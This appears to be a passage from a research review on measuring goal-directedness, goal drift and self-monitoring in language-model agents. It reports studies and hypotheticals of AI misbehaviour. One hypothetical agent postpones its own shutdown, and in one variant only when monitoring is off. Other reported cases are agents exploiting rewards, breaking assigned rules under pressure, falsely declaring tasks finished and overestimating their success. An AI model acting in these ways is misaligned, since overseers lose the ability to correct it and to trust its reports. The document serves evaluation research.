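Here π_β is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the action the mouse took, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E is an average over its actual behaviour. The best match is an agent that also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. Its predictions have an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

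This version requires the observer to know the goal. When the observer doesn't, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score across a set of candidate goals, or across every goal that depends on variables chosen in advance, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The choice of variables matters a great deal, because any fixed pattern of behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving that way. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

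They also proved that if an agent's decisions affect its goal only through some intermediate condition, the agent scores at least as high for the condition as for the goal. Suppose the overnight agent can affect the conversion only by postponing the server's shutdown. It would then score at least as high for keeping the server on as for finishing the records, and an observer using MEG couldn't tell whether the agent valued staying on for its own sake.

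MEG doesn't separate an agent's ability from how fully the agent uses it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that tries its best but goes wrong one time in five gets the same 0.19 as a healthy mouse with only a moderate interest in cheese, unless the observer includes the poor sense of smell in the model. Scores also depend on how hard the task is. When MacDermott and colleagues made success easier in a simulated grid of 40 squares, by widening the goal from one square to as many as four, a perfect agent's score fell because an easy success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The calculation requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which they warn may be impractical in environments much larger than this grid.

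Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. The score can change depending on whether the mouse's goal is described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and on whether a mouse that would only eat the cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting it. Adding a second mouse that competes for the cheese quickly makes the calculation unmanageable, because each mouse's best move then depends on the other's. In their view, a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover an unknown goal, but it matters less when an experimenter assigns the goal and decides how to score it, because different agents can then at least be compared on one description.

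### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed the problem of ability directly. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

Each term is an average result over many runs. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than an agent choosing at random. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

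In an invented example, a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. Towers built from two randomly picked blocks average 15.0 cm. Separate tests of the model's measuring suggest that it could average 17.2 cm, a little below the 17.5 cm possible with perfect knowledge of the heights. Its towers actually average 16.5 cm, so its score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. A second model that is worse at measuring might be capable of only 16.5 cm, and it would score 1 if its towers reached that same average.

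Full ability is the difficult term to estimate. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model only part of a task, such as finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of the same size but always acted on its estimates. The simulation added recorded errors to a set of true block heights, picked the two blocks with the tallest estimates and calculated the true height of the resulting tower. They used this approach for four tasks, repeating the simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting.

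| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and divide all the blocks into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random changes to some actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
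| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds. The team also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them from the results because they often made up the environment's replies.

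Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information. The clearest sign was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, which is roughly the average height difference between one block and the next tallest in a set of five.

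Goal-directedness did not depend only on ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

Everitt and colleagues also adapted tests of human motivation, such as measuring how long people keep trying to solve anagrams when some are impossible. They asked models to stack 15 blocks, and made the tower fall once it reached a preset height. The model could then stop or start again. In one run, an earlier version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11, started again and stacked all 15. Except for the Gemini models, how readily a model rebuilt matched its ranking in the main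 results.

Rebuilding the tower suggests goal persistence, but it isn't always the better choice. The message after the tower fell blamed strong winds and gave the model the option to stop. A model that believed the message could reasonably have concluded that another tower would fall too, and stopping would then have been good self-regulation. The test can't distinguish that decision from a lack of interest in the tower.

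The team also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Adding "Really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with the encouragement, it still did much worse than its measured abilities would have allowed.

### Other explanations for the shortfall

A model could also do worse on a larger task because the conversation is longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues gave the three Gemini models the stages one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block before asking for the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, even though the conversation was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

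Models may also be bad at combining tasks they can do separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports results on problems that chain several steps together. Depending on the task, a small Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of the problems for which it could do every step alone. The failure rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents, which may meet most of a travel plan's constraints and still produce a plan that fails as a whole.

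Errors building up over several steps explain part of this pattern. An agent that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time. The simulations by Everitt and colleagues account for this, but not for a separate difficulty in combining the steps, which could explain some of the low scores. That difficulty is a less natural explanation when a model states that it should measure again and then doesn't.

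Everitt and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained some models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Such a model would balance the assigned goal against this habit, much as a person balances a task against saving energy. If so, the low score accurately reflects how fully the model pursues the goal, and its training explains why it doesn't pursue the goal more fully.

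The tests may now be too easy to show differences between models. According to an online commentary titled *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves little room to detect improvement in later models. The commentary adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts and whose result testers can calculate from performance on those parts, conditions that few office jobs meet.

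No one appears to have repeated the block tests on newer models. *BABA-Bench* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It gives agents long patient-advocacy cases with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached it in any of its 87 incomplete runs, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

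This looks like the early stopping that Everitt and colleagues found, but in much newer agents and a more realistic job. However, it happened mainly because the agents didn't find the route to the required outcomes. Many also seem to have believed they were done. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished may still have been pursuing the goal as hard as it could.

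### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have stopped pursuing its goal or may be mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by examining a model's internal states as well as its moves. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

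The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right.

Keys affected the model's behaviour even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the model collected it 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour was milder than that of the key-hoarding agent in Thorstad's example, since it ignored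 the useless key in most runs when the door was gone.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). One probe tried to reconstruct the map from the activations just before the model began to reason, and correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified at most 39%. The better probe nearly always marked the true goal square as the goal, but often marked its neighbours too. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

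Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The probe got the first five moves right, in order, at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe had reconstructed. On average across grid sizes, 58% would have been. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the grid, and that the model was still moving towards the goal's location in that representation.

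That reading is plausible, but the 58% is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Some wrong moves will count as right by chance even on an inaccurate map, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal in an open grid. Across all moves, the reconstructed map fitted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid (about 83% against 87%). The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but each extra position makes it easier for a move to count as right.

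A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers together, either where the map appears in the prompt or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study shows that GPT-OSS-20B holds a rough map and part of a plan, but leaves open how much either one controls its moves.

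### Proposed scales for persistence

Boddy and Joseph want to use probes to measure and adjust an agent's tendencies while it runs. They divide agency into three dimensions: independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. Preference rigidity is the extent to which a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. An agent that rewrites every program in its preferred style, whatever the job requires, would score high on rigidity.

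For goal persistence, developers would record a model's activations in multi-step scenarios and train a linear probe to read how persistent the model is. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push the activations:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activations in one layer, v is the direction for persistence and α is how strongly the activations are pushed along v. An operator would set a slider between −1 and 1, and software would adjust α until the first probe's reading matched the setting. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might need high persistence but little independence.

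A working slider would be very useful for the question of cause, because an experimenter could change persistence without changing autonomy. Boddy and Joseph haven't tested one. The grid-world results give some reason to doubt that it would work, since linear probes did badly at reading the map and changes to single layers didn't affect the model's moves. Persistence may be easier to read than a map, but someone would have to show that.

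*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test, FIT-Eval, that relies only on observable behaviour. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They would test purpose by trying to redirect the system to another goal, and temporal commitment by interrupting it during a long task. These two scales come closest to measuring goal-directedness and goal persistence.

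| Score | Purpose | Temporal commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no goal and only reacts | Abandons tasks at once |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easy to redirect | Persists for two or three steps |
| 2 | Keeps a goal in one context or for a short time | Reliably continues medium-length tasks |
| 3 | Keeps a goal despite distractions | Keeps to long plans under mild disturbance |
| 4 | Forms lasting policies that carry over to new contexts | Continues despite severe or hostile disturbance |

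The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, with the top level starting at 3.6. This average can hide whether an agent acts on its own initiative, which is the difference that matters most here. An agent that pursues any goal it receives but never starts anything itself might score 4 each for purpose, temporal commitment and coherence, 3 for foresight and 0 for volition. Its average would be 3.0, the same as that of an agent that scores 3 on every scale and does launch its own plans.

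The temporal commitment scale also partly measures ability. An agent that loses its instructions when the scaffold summarises a long conversation would score low, even if it worked steadily towards whatever it could still remember. Chiappetta and Mahari partly intend this. They regard persistence as something designers control through memory, planning and tools, and suggest reducing an agent's memory to make it less persistent. They describe FIT-Eval as a proposal that still needs validation, and haven't scored any real system with it. Other researchers have measured goal drift over long runs directly.

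### Autonomy in these tests

All eight models had the same freedom in the block tests, because nobody approved their moves or answered their questions. The differences between them must therefore have come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. This fits the view that training causes both autonomy and persistence. But that view also predicts that each model will behave much the same at different levels of freedom, which can't be checked by testing at only one level. The grid-world study has the same limit, because telling a model to "really go for it" changes how much the user seems to care about the result but not how much freedom the model has.

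The check on long conversations came closest to varying autonomy. Everitt and colleagues asked for one height at a time, taking over the planning the models otherwise did themselves, and the models generally performed better. This is weak evidence against the idea that freedom makes a model pursue its goal more fully. However, the step-by-step requests also made each height a separate goal, so the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

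None of these tests let the model choose its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares five leading models with people on a task where both could choose what to work on. The people typically learned broadly and made steady progress. Some of the models found ways to exploit the reward instead, and others did badly throughout despite their general ability. A high score for pursuing an assigned goal is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do when it chooses its own.

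The drop in measurements can also distort comparisons of agents in everyday use. People tend to give longer tasks to agents that work alone, and models took less care over each part of a longer task. Unsupervised agents could therefore look less goal-directed than supervised ones even if supervision made no difference.

An experimenter could avoid this by keeping the five-block task the same and changing only whether a person has to approve the model's choice of blocks. The score should use the model's first proposal, because later ones would also reflect the persistence of an approver who replies "measure them again". If first proposals averaged 16.5 cm with and without an approver, the model would score 0.68 in both conditions, and autonomy would have made no difference. If the average rose to 16.9 cm without an approver, the score would rise to 0.86, which would suggest that the model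 works harder when nobody else will catch its mistakes.

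## Tests of goal-keeping and consistency over long tasks

Building a tower of blocks is a short task, so it can't show whether an agent keeps the same goal over hours of work. An agent might start converting records as instructed, then begin to favour speed over accuracy because repeated messages mention the backlog. Researchers have tested for this kind of gradual change, which they call goal drift. They have also tested whether agents become erratic during long runs, failing differently each time without taking up another goal.

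### Goal drift at a simulated investment fund

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input, gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited only one of these goals. Each step represented a trading quarter, in which the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell.

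In the 30-step pressure test, the agent also read emails from unhappy stakeholders, news of more successful competitors and distracting technical questions. Once it started to drift, it read articles praising its new strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

In the switching test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later. The agent had to notice when the fund met a stated condition, such as reaching a certain size, and then go back to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the longest phases filled about 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers scored the ten steps that followed, with and without added pressure.

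They compared each run with an undisturbed one and calculated two scores:

Drift by action = share of the budget put into the right stocks in the undisturbed run − the same share in the test run

Drift by inaction = share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks in the test run − the same share in the undisturbed run

If an agent normally puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks but only 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2 for drift by action. If it ends the switching test with 50% of its portfolio still in the wrong stocks, compared with 5% in the undisturbed run, it scores 0.45 for drift by inaction. The researchers counted negative results as zero before averaging over 20 random seeds. Chance differences between runs can therefore produce a small positive average even without drift, so only the larger scores are good evidence of drift.

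| Model | Drift by action under pressure (profit goal, short prompt) | After a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None by action in 240 runs; 0.72 by inaction in the hardest setting |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | More drift after longer phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none by action without added pressure, but increasing drift by inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 steps |

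The two stronger models drifted most under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. A longer prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, nearly eliminated drift in this test. The high drift scores may therefore not show that the models were losing track of the goal. A fund manager who receives repeated complaints from stakeholders could reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities have changed, unless the firm has already ruled that out.

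Agents still drifted in the switching test, which used the longer prompt throughout. They often bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, despite instructions in the prompt to do so. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named a goal other than the assigned one, or a mixture of the two, in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

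### Why longer runs led to more drift

A longer run puts more text between the instructions and the current decision, gives the agent a larger portfolio to rearrange, and leaves a longer record of the agent doing something else. Arike and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the history the agent saw.

The first test replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower than after a real temporary phase, so distance from the instructions can't explain most of the drift. The second test kept the portfolio but deleted the history, except for the system prompt. Drift then stopped increasing with the length of the phase, which rules out portfolio size as the cause of that increase and points to the record of past behaviour.

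In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these strings an agent had in its history, the worse it did at returning to its task, as if it were continuing the pattern. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations between these scores and the original drift were not statistically significant.

Together, the tests suggest that what an agent has been doing matters more than how long it has been working. An agent that has converted 10,000 records correctly is more likely to convert the next one correctly, because it tends to continue what it has been doing. If it spent the first half of the night on a different job, the same tendency makes it less likely to convert the records correctly.

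### Newer models and inherited drift

Newer models drift much less in the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Over 30 steps of pressure to lower emissions, these models kept to the profit goal with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again.

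The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. The new model received the old model's history and portfolio, with the original profit goal still in the system prompt, and continued for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

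GPT-5.1 was the only model to recover every time when the inherited run included a 32-step temporary phase. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their score depends on the whole portfolio. When a fund has invested all its money, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. An agent that inherits $8 million in the wrong stocks and $2 million in the right ones starts with a score of 0.8. If it invests the next $2 million correctly but sells nothing, the score falls only to 8/12, or 0.67. This agent has disobeyed an explicit instruction to use the whole portfolio, but it hasn't taken up the previous agent's goal.

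An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let models maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to tell them to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Pursuing one goal for many steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent is guided by that goal, because an agent that was only continuing an established pattern would look the same until the goal changed.

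The inherited history caused less drift in a simulated emergency room, where models were assigned to see insured patients before uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a run with pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect the difference arises because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they suggest that the models' own values or the length of the simulation could also explain it.

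### Drift towards a model's own values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, moved the test to software development. An agent handled 12 coding requests in random order, with a rule to follow in its system prompt. One such rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule, and the researchers recorded whether the agent broke the rule at each step.

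GPT-5 mini never broke the rule at first, but by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. In a separate test, the rule was to leave personal data identifiable. GPT-5 mini almost always followed it until comments urged the model to protect privacy, then broke it nearly every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke this rule in response to privacy comments, but arguments for the security check rarely changed its behaviour. Drift away from security or privacy was much rarer. The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which sometimes stopped anonymising data when comments said that anonymising made the data less useful.

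The agents more readily abandoned rules that conflicted with values developers usually try to instil, which suggests that training influenced the drift. The effect of length is harder to isolate because an agent on its ninth request had also read more comments than an agent on its first. The rising violation rate could therefore come from repeated arguments rather than a longer run. Some comments were made to look like official notices from the company's lawyers. Following such a notice is a mistake if an attacker wrote it but sensible if the company's policy has changed, and an agent working alone may have no way to check.

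*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, says that drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". A supervisor who approves actions one at a time will therefore find it hard to catch. The paper proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift during the run.

Some long runs fail much more abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up. Since the same model with the same instructions succeeded in other runs, the collapses do not clearly show that it adopted another goal.

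### Whether failures become less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of inconsistency by giving a model the same task many times. They divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0. A score close to 1 means nearly all the error comes from differences between runs. The term "hot mess" comes from an earlier essay by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that more intelligent beings tend to have objectives that conflict and change more.

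The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software. The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In an example the researchers chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every run, so its answers showed no settled position on its own survival.

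On every task, error-incoherence increased with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that took longer than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

That comparison removes differences in difficulty but doesn't show that reasoning longer makes a model inconsistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence against length as the cause, because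 the experimenters set the budget. When attempts run longer naturally, a model may be reasoning for longer because the attempt is already going badly.

### What the coding result measures

On SWE-bench, the researchers scored each unit test, a small program that checks one part of the software, as 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in 70% of runs. The target is 1 and the average result is 0.7, which gives:

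- bias² = (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09
- variance = 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21
- error = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30
- error-incoherence = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7

For any single pass-or-fail test, variance divided by error equals the pass rate. With a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the ratio is p. An agent that passes 95% of the time scores 0.95, while one that passes 5% of the time scores 0.05. A higher score on a single test, which would make the agent a "hotter mess", therefore means that it passes more reliably.

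When a task has several tests, error-incoherence is an average of their pass rates, with more weight on the tests that fail more often. If one test never passes and another passes 90% of the time, the error-incoherence is 0.09 / 1.1, or about 0.08. If the agent then improves enough to pass the first test in 30% of runs, the figure rises to 0.30 / 0.8, or about 0.38, so its errors look much less coherent even though it has become better at the task.

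On the coding tasks, long and short attempts had about the same success rate, but the failures in long attempts were more often on tests that the agent passed at other times. More of those failures would probably disappear on a rerun. This is weak evidence about what the agent was trying to do. An agent that failed the same test in all 30 runs, but because of a different bug each time, would have an error-incoherence of 0 despite its erratic behaviour.

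The arithmetic also weakens one objection to the study. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique by RobertM, calls the length result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes count as variance. But on a single pass-or-fail test, more mistakes lower the pass rate and therefore the error-incoherence. If long coding tasks are harder, that difficulty alone would tend to lower the measure.

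### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues found no simple relationship between a model's size and the consistency of its errors. Errors might become more consistent with size if capable models naturally develop consistent goals. Larger Qwen3 models did make more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

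The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The models seemed to learn what the target was before they learned to reach it reliably. The result is clear, but the target was built into every training example, so the task is very different from an agent working out what a user wants.

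The weakest evidence is Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, which the paper reports again. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less consistent. These rankings by 11 people are evidence about people's impressions more than about intelligence.

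RobertM objected that in most experiments comparing model sizes, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main settings showed a clear rise. Those two are the survey and the small trained models, so they provide little evidence about commercial agents. After the criticism, the team revised the blog post about the paper to describe "an inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence, which seems accurate.

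### Do inconsistent errors count against a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM's main complaint is that this argument relies heavily on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". Under the paper's measure, a model that makes very few errors, nearly all of them from variance, would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

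Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the central inference. He argues that developers will keep reducing the number of errors, and the open question is what kind will remain. A deceptive agent with a hidden goal should repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. If the errors are mostly variance, any wrong goal the model pursues is unlikely to stay the same between runs. A commenter defending the paper adds that an agent that picked a new goal at random in each run would probably also lose track of its goal within a run, and so achieve little.

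RobertM replies that a deceptive agent could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. Suppose the company turns off monitoring in 3 of the overnight agent's 100 runs, and the agent postpones its shutdown only in those three. An evaluator who scores each run 1 if the agent leaves the schedule alone and 0 if it changes it finds an average of 0.97 and an error-incoherence of 0.97 across all 100 runs, so the behaviour looks like a rare accident. If the evaluator separates the runs by whether monitoring was on, the variance disappears, because the agent always leaves the schedule alone when monitored and always changes it otherwise.

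Inconsistent errors are good evidence against a wrong goal that an agent competently pursues under all the conditions tested, but weak evidence against strategic behaviour, which by definition changes with the circumstances. Evaluators therefore need to know which circumstances matter before they average over the runs.

Consistent errors are equally poor evidence of a wrong goal, because a model may miss the same question every time simply because it doesn't know the answer. RobertM makes this point about the small trained models, whose bias came from limited ability. Another commenter objects that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker, where a predictable player loses. This objection is a problem for any measure that scores individual moves, but less so for the coding tests, which score only whether the final program works.

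Errors that vary from run to run can have different causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes between agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have the information but weigh it badly. Its author predicts that lost information explains most of the increase in these errors as tasks get longer, and proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, its values probably didn't cause the error.

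No one appears to have run that test on these errors, but the drift experiments suggest that a reminder would work only some of the time. Deleting the history stopped drift from growing with length, which fits the idea that the history had crowded out the instructions. But several of the newer models that took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio could already identify the right goal and still didn't fully act on it, so a reminder might not have helped them. This matters for autonomy because a supervisor who checks in every hour supplies reminders that an unattended agent doesn't get. None of these studies varied how often a person checked in.

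## Tests of whether agents monitor and correct themselves

An agent working without a supervisor has to catch its own mistakes. If the overnight agent misreads a date format, nobody will point this out before morning. Researchers have mostly tested the abilities this requires one at a time: noticing an error, estimating the chance of success, adjusting effort or spending, changing the plan, and stopping or asking for help.

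### Noticing an error

In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent wrote notes on a failed attempt and read them before trying again. The notes helped, but the method first needed a way to tell that the attempt had failed. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models give themselves worse feedback when they aren't told which answers are right.

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know any better, or may know better and not check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own answer contains the error and the model continues from there. In the other, the user makes the error. One Llama model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but simply ended its turn when the same statement appeared in its own answer. Tsui measured the gap as:

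Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start checking without a prompt.

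The 64.5% figure applies only to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to correct many of the rest.

The 14 models were not reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. With planted errors, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, or 90% with "Wait" added, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached it 91% of the time without the added word. Training data probably explains much of the difference. In several ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets cut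 its blind spot by 76%.

Visible checking is weak evidence that a model is correcting its mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of their rechecks confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many first answers were already right. But the models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what good self-regulation requires.

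### Estimating the chance of success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 difficult software repairs. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. For the finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%. The estimated and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

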